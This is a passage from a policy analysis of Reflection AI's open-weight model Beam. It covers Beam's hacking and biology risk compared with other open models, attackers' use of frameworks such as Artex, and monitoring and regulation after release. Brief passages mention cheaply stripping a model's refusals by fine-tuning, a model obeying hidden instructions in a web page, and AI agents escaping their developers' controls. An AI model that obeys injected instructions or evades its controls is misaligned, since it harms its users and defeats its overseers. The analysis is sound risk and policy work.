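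### Beam against the models already available

Reflection's own figures support the argument that Beam adds little risk. Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, about a point behind GLM-5.2, while Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6, Pogorelec reported. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Beam was 0.4 points ahead of GLM-5.2 but 29.8 points behind DeepSeek's model. Reflection also acknowledged that Kimi K3 was ahead on raw capability, according to Constantin.

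Beam looks weaker in an outside ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It scored 30, tenth among open-weight models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The leading open model at the time, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. In its Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 46, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 30, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 and Beam scores 18. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen's 27 billion parameters need about 54 gigabytes of memory, while Beam needs about a terabyte. Someone without access to a large server could therefore get similar general ability from a much smaller model.

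The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. A malicious user might therefore not have needed to remove any refusals from GLM-5.2. Even if Beam's refusals are easy to remove, someone who removes them may end up with roughly what GLM-5.2 already provided in June.

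### Why general scores are weak evidence about danger

The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. None of its nine tests is specifically about hacking or weapons. A model could score well by writing good business reports and answering physics questions, and those skills don't help anyone break into a network.

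Two models with very different general scores can be about equally good at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the current index, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33. But DeepSeek's model did slightly better on Moonshot's test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, because Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Developers' choices about training data can evidently affect hacking ability as much as general ability does.

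Even within hacking, two models that look equally dangerous on one test can score far apart on another. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

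GLM-5.2 is the most useful comparison for Beam, because the two have similar coding scores and governments have tested how well GLM-5.2 can hack. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the network attack, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders,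 so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

If Beam's hacking ability matches its coding scores, it should perform at roughly this level. When Reflection released Beam, attackers could already download a better model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. To add much risk of this kind, Beam would have to do such work more reliably or for less money.

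Biology is harder to judge because AISI warns that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities, and a model that is mediocre at coding might still be good at explaining laboratory work. To compare Beam directly with the strongest earlier open models, testers could remove Beam's refusals, run all the models on the same hacking and biology tests, and count the tasks that only Beam can complete.

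### The gap between open and closed models

Closed models were also already available, although their safeguards make them harder to misuse. In general ability, the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a public closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

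The gap depends partly on when someone measures it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. No open model had overtaken it 29 days later, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger private models.

Epoch AI estimated that the gap in hacking was six to seven months on October 16, the day Reflection released Beam. It based this on GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index at the time. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since. It matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, and its weights came out four to five months after Mythos 5.

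Public tests may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. AISI's estimates for hacking may instead overstate the gap, because AISI did not tune its testing to get the best performance out of each open model.

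AISI treats the gap between the best closed and open models as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It found that this gap had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months by the summer of 2026. A new open model shortens the gap only if it is better at hacking than every earlier open model, and nothing published suggests that Beam is.

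### Attackers already use open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A hacking framework is software that gives a model tools and directs it through the steps of an attack. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models on someone else's servers, so attackers don't depend entirely on downloaded weights.

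The most prominent framework is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer released in August. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that it can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. The FBI said that people with little technical skill could use it to attack several targets at once, and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The developer eventually took Artex down, but others had already copied it, and the copies continue to spread.

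These attacks caused harm without requiring an exceptional model. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also produce a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders detect them. In December the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces associated with Artex (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

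None of these accounts links an attack to Beam. The NCSC did not name any AI model, so its account can't rule out that some attackers used Beam after October 16. But the rise began in September, before the public could download Beam. Because Artex works with any model, an attacker who could not get Beam could have used another one.

### Small steps, low costs and wider use

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small steps can add up. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an amateur's chance of a successful attack by two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the one before, but together they have raised the chance by 20 points. The Centre for Future Generations had a similar worry about how OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss.

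Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in January 2026, as well as with the latest release. Supporters can reply that small steps are safer than a sudden jump because defenders have time to respond to each one. That reply is weaker if the steps come faster than hospitals and software companies can fix their systems. The objection applies less to Beam than to models that set new records, because Beam's scores were no higher than those of existing models.

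A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still widen access to cyberattack capabilities if it is cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. That model got less far into the main network than the others, but someone searching thousands of small companies for an easy target may prefer many cheap attempts to a few good ones. Reflection designed Beam to use few tokens, so it is worth testing whether Beam would widen access in this way.

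The reply is that attackers already had cheap models. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a lower price and a much higher score than Beam. But a model with more expensive tokens can still cost less per task if it uses fewer of them. Marshall points out that Reflection left DeepSeek out of its chart comparing models' scores with the number of tokens they use, so it is unclear whether Beam costs less than V4.1 Flash per completed task. Nobody has published the cost of a successful attack with Beam.

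Beam's permissive licence and Western origin may also help it spread to places where Chinese models such as Kimi and GLM don't. FutureSearch notes that Reflection has agreements covering 17 US national laboratories and classified Pentagon networks. If Beam has a fault, such as obeying hidden instructions in a web page, the fault could affect organisations that would never have installed a Chinese model. More copies on poorly protected servers would also give criminals more machines to take over.

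Criminals don't obey bans on Chinese models, so Beam being American gives them little they didn't already have. For a bank or laboratory, the added risk depends on what it would otherwise use. If the alternative is a closed American model, Beam may add some risk of accidents, because the developer can't correct every copy. If it would otherwise quietly use a Chinese model despite worries about backdoors, switching to Beam could reduce the risk. Either way, the bank can limit the damage by restricting what the model can reach on its network. These users have more reason than criminals to want Reflection's safety report, since their main concern is how Beam behaves when nobody is misusing it.

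### Competition with China

Supporters of American open models extend the marginal-risk argument to whole countries. They say that if American companies hold back, users will turn to Chinese models and the world will be no safer. Marshall reports that many American companies already use Chinese open models because they cost less. Axios reported in August that Chinese laboratories were tuning their open models for cybersecurity tasks while some American laboratories slowed releases over security risks.

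In June, the newsletter Risky Business made a related argument in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It agreed with Western security agencies that nobody can now confine AI's hacking skills to well-meaning users, because open models are close behind closed ones. On this view, governments and companies would do better to strengthen their defences than to argue over access to one model. But open models were still several months behind in hacking, and a company can fix a lot of flaws in that time.

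For a model at Beam's level, the argument from competition is fairly strong. Z.ai and Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so those models will remain available even if both companies stop publishing weights. Keeping Beam private would have denied Western users an alternative to them without taking anything away from attackers.

The argument that attackers already have an equally capable model is weaker for future models, because Chinese companies may not keep releasing their best work freely. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. The weights were public by late September, but the delay shows that a Chinese developer can also be cautious about a model's hacking ability. If Chinese companies held back a dangerous model, an American company that released an equally capable one could no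 longer make this argument.

Developers can also use this argument to justify almost any release. An American developer can point to Moonshot, and Moonshot can point to Meta and Amazon. If each treats the other's next model as inevitable, neither has a reason to wait, even if both would prefer a slower pace. An agreement on testing before release could help, but each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

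Critics add that a release like Beam can speed up the race by giving rivals something to beat. Supporters can reply that the race was already well under way. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after Reflection published Beam's, too soon for Beam to have prompted the development of such a large model. Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before Beam. Reflection's October 5 announcement may have influenced that timing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

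Beam's effect on Reflection's own next model may matter more. The company said Beam's scores were still climbing when its four weeks of reinforcement learning ended, which suggests that more training would make it stronger. FutureSearch, citing The Information, writes that Reflection planned a larger model for early 2027, and gives the company an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index at some point before 2028. Reflection could not defend releasing a top-ranked model by pointing to a stronger open one, and would need direct evidence about what malicious users could do with it.

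## What governments can monitor and regulate after release

Olson's claim that open models can be harder to monitor holds up well. Only the owner sees what happens on a private copy of Beam, though hosting companies and computing providers still see some of how people use the model. The claim about regulation needs a qualification, because a government can do little about copies that people already have but could have tested or delayed Beam before October 16 as easily as a closed model. No known rule required Reflection to wait. The American testing framework did not cover open models, and Reflection used too little computing power on Beam for the main state laws to apply. It is less clear whether the European Union's stricter rules apply.

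### What a private copy hides

Governments rarely monitor AI users directly and rely on records that companies keep. When police suspect a hacker used a closed model, they can seek a court order for the account's logs. If the hacker ran Beam on a private server, there is no account to close and no logs unless the hacker kept some. Police can seize the server if they can find it.

Reflection also can't force people who have downloaded Beam to update it. A regulator could press Reflection to publish a corrected version, but Reflection couldn't tell the regulator how many people had switched to it.

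Releasing the weights also makes it hard to know how common a problem is. The developer of a closed model can count how many accounts ask about nerve agents in a month. Reflection can count only the requests to its own hosted version, which people with bad intentions have good reason to avoid, so its count would be too low by an unknown amount.

### Who can still see something

Hosting companies can see the most about how Beam is used. Because Beam needs about a terabyte of memory, many users will pay a host rather than buy servers. Olson reports that open models have at times accounted for most usage on platforms serving many models. A government could require hosts to keep records, filter requests for malware or check who their customers are. These measures would catch careless criminals, but others would move to a host in another country or to their own hardware.

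Download sites such as Hugging Face can take down a version of Beam that someone has altered to comply with any request, and can give investigators what they know about the uploader. Removal wouldn't delete existing copies, but it would make altered versions harder to find for people who can't do the fine-tuning themselves.

Large computing providers know who is training a big model long before the public does. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $150 million a month, from July 2026 through 2029, for chips in its Colossus 2 data centre. Reflection also ran the practice environments for Beam's reinforcement learning on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Marshall reports that these peaked at 883,006 virtual processors across 23 clusters. Few customers rent on that scale, so a rule requiring providers to report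 the largest training runs could give a government months of warning. Such a rule would be much less useful against someone removing a model's refusals. The hostile fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* study took two chips for 17 hours, which a provider could not tell apart from other small rentals.

Finally, governments can learn about misuse from incident reports. The FBI could publish traces of the Artex hacking tool without knowing which model was behind each attack, because the evidence was on victims' networks. Discussing AI agents that had escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. For open models, a reporting rule would also have to cover hosts and victims, since they may learn of an attack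 before the developer does.

### The June order and the exemption for open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release.

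*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to the legal publication Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a system without an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

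Officials went through the finished framework with AI companies on August 4. Axios reported that day that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models are exempt. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

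Nine days later, the administration seemed to be changing its mind. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing a report in WIRED, said the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the best closed ones. It is not publicly known whether the change took effect before Beam's release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The change probably wouldn't have applied to Beam anyway, since Beam was behind even the best open models.

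The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so putting both through the same checkpoint would add paperwork without protecting people equally. The life cycles do differ, but that is a reason to test open models before release, since their faults are harder to correct afterwards.

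A better argument for the exemption is that the developers Washington worries about most would ignore the framework, which relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Brookings similarly warned in August that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries. But a voluntary review need not be much of a penalty. To complete a 30-day review before October 16, Reflection would have had to submit Beam by September 16, when it may still have been finishing the model. It could have submitted a nearly finished version or released Beam a few weeks later.

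Being exempt from federal review may also hurt companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some people in the industry feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank choosing between Beam and a closed model that had passed a federal review might well see the review as a reason to pay more.

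### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

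Reflection is not one of the six companies that joined the accord. The accord does cover some open models, because Meta and Nvidia both publish weights. Joining would not have affected the testing of Beam, since the accord's first deadline falls eleven weeks after the release. Nvidia has funded Reflection and SpaceX rents it chips, so either could ask it to adopt the same controls, but neither is known to have done so.

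### Withdrawing a closed model and withdrawing weights

The government had already gone well beyond voluntary review. On June 12, ten days after the order, it forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may leave the country or reach foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, according to an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

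OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that an order presented as voluntary had created an involuntary approval system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this approach arbitrary. The commentator also suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to Claude's military use.

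Whatever the motive, the action worked in the narrow sense that Anthropic could switch the models off. Anthropic could also switch them back on, so if the government made a mistake, Anthropic and its customers lost 19 days.

If the Commerce Department had sent Reflection the same order about Beam on October 15, it would have worked just as well, because Reflection had not yet released the weights. On November 15, Reflection could have shut its hosted version and taken down the Hugging Face page, and American hosts such as Baseten could have stopped selling access. But the order would mainly have stopped people who obey American law, because a company in Berlin or a criminal in Minsk with a copy could have kept using it and put the weights back online.

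The law also gives the government less power over a model after release. American export rules generally don't cover software and technology already published without restrictions, and courts haven't settled whether the constitutional right to free speech covers model weights. A government that is unsure about an open model therefore has a strong reason to act before release. But letting officials block a model in secret, using criteria the developer can't read, would allow the same abuse that critics saw in June.

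### Laws that depend on training compute

California, New York and the European Union decide which models need the most scrutiny partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is easy to estimate before anyone has tested the model, and models trained with more of it are usually more capable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

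New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. It applies to developers above the same revenue level and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have applied to Beam's release even though Reflection is a New York company.

Both laws also face pressure from the federal government. Another law firm's summary, Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, connects the June order to a December 2025 order that aims to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need help from the courts or Congress.

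The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on August 2, 2026.

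The Act exempts developers of open models from most of its documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Beam's Apache licence should qualify, so the EU's requirements for Reflection depend mostly on whether Beam's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

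### Which side of the line Beam falls on

Pretraining is the easy part to estimate. Each active parameter needs about six operations for each token of training data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For Beam's 23 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens, that gives:

6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. But the EU counts all the computing power a developer uses before release to make a model more capable, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Beam's reinforcement learning, which ran on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, should therefore count.

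One way to estimate the computation in that run is from the hardware. A GB300 can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Over four weeks, 10,500 of them could do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training achieves only a share of this, called utilisation. Reflection hasn't published its utilisation, so the table uses three possible values, assuming that every chip ran for the full four weeks.

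| Utilisation | Reinforcement learning (operations) | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The total crosses 10²⁵ at a utilisation of about 11%. Good pretraining runs often exceed that, but utilisation tends to be lower in reinforcement learning. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle while data arrives from memory, and the chips may also be idle while the model's code runs.

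The speed of Reflection's pretraining can be used to roughly estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning. Constantin reports that pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GB300s, or about 9% utilisation if it took the full four weeks. At that speed, reinforcement learning would bring the total to 8.9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. If pretraining took only 23 days, the chips ran faster, and the same calculation puts the total just above the threshold.

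The other way is to estimate compute from the model's attempts at tasks. Reflection reported more than 100 million of them. If the model generated every token and then learned from it, each token took about eight operations per active parameter. The total would pass 10²⁵ operations only if the average attempt were longer than about 365,000 tokens. Beam's context window allows attempts of that length, but the average would be unusually high. At a more ordinary average of 100,000 tokens, the total would be about 5.1 × 10²⁴.

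Beam is therefore probably below the EU threshold, but not by a safe margin. Both methods leave out the midtraining, the separate safety model and the work of merging it into Beam, and the second also leaves out the extra computation for very long attempts. Reflection has the records to settle the question. The run could not realistically have reached California's threshold, since even perfect utilisation would have brought the total to only 6.7 × 10²⁵. The chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but reaching the threshold would still have required about three-quarters of their maximum speed, which isn't realistic.

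The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is also only a presumption. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't one. Reflection seems to have prepared for the stricter rules, since the "systemic risks" in its undated job advertisement match those in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

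If Beam counted as a systemic risk, the Commission could order Reflection to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the order would not affect copies people already had.

The Act also does little to regulate people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Beam, that threshold is at least 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads an "uncensored" Beam would have none of these duties.

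Training compute is a rough guide to a model's danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute and their choice of training data also matters. The thresholds may matter more for Reflection's next model. A training run with ten times Beam's compute would clearly exceed the EU's threshold, and could exceed California's if Beam's compute was near the top of the estimates.

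### The government as a customer

Reflection dealt with the US government long before it released Beam. Forlini reports that in May 2026 the company agreed to supply models to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, in addition to its agreement with the Department of Energy. The list of press coverage on Reflection's website dates the Pentagon agreement, which is for classified networks, to May 1 and the Department of Energy agreement to May 22. It also includes a Washington Post item from May 26 about Reflection's arrival in Washington. At meetings in Washington before the October launch, Reflection explained its "AI factory", a plan for institutions to build their own AI systems on its models. It is not known whether officials asked for changes to Beam.

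A customer this large can ask for terms that no law requires. Both departments signed up before Reflection had released any model, so they could have made acceptance depend on a hostile fine-tuning test, a copy of the full safety report or a promise to tell them about faults within a day. It is not publicly known whether either agreement has such terms. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House's cyber office was developing a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state or local governments used them. It also reported that the Commerce Department had just agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models.

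The Pentagon has the most leverage before release. If it had refused to accept Beam until Reflection corrected a fault, Reflection would probably have made the correction for everyone, since maintaining two versions is expensive. After release, the Pentagon can still demand a better version for its own networks or cancel the agreement, but neither would make other people's copies safer.

Releasing a model's weights also leaves the developer less able to set conditions on its use. Reflection AI promises public-sector customers "full control over governance, security, and long-term operation". Anthropic could insist on limits to the military use of Claude because the government needed its cooperation. Beam's licence has no such limits, so a military can use the model without a contract with Reflection. That will appeal to governments worried about depending on one company, but may not appeal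 to people who worry about what governments do with AI.

### Acting earlier, or on users and hosts

Supporters of open models can reply that regulators need to act at a different point. Governments can't recall a published chemistry textbook either, but they control dangerous chemistry by licensing laboratories, restricting ingredients and prosecuting poisoners.

The reply is convincing for ordinary users. Hacking a hospital is a crime whichever model wrote the code. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, whether or not the model is open. A banking regulator can require a bank to list the models it runs, test them and limit what they can reach on its network. Rules can also stop law-abiding organisations from using particular models. Hoefer told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models are "an access and procurement fight" which the government is negotiating separately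 from its testing framework.

Rules on hosts could affect more users, because one host may serve thousands of customers. The rules would have to apply to any capable open model, since a customer denied access to Beam could use Kimi or GLM on the same host. They would work best if many countries adopted them.

The comparison with chemistry is weaker for people who intend serious harm. A hacker with a copy of a model needs only a computer and a target, so there are no ingredients to track as there are with poisons. Prosecution comes after the damage, and may never happen if the attacker lives in a country that won't cooperate. For biological weapons, a government could still control some of the materials, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders.

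That leaves rules that apply before release, such as the tiered access that Özcan and colleagues propose. Governments could enforce such rules, since Reflection held the only full copy of Beam until October 16 and rented its chips from companies that governments could easily contact. To apply the rules well, officials would need advance notice of a model, time to test it and published criteria for stopping its release. Reflection gave some people in Washington advance notice of Beam through its meetings there, but no law is known to have required it to.
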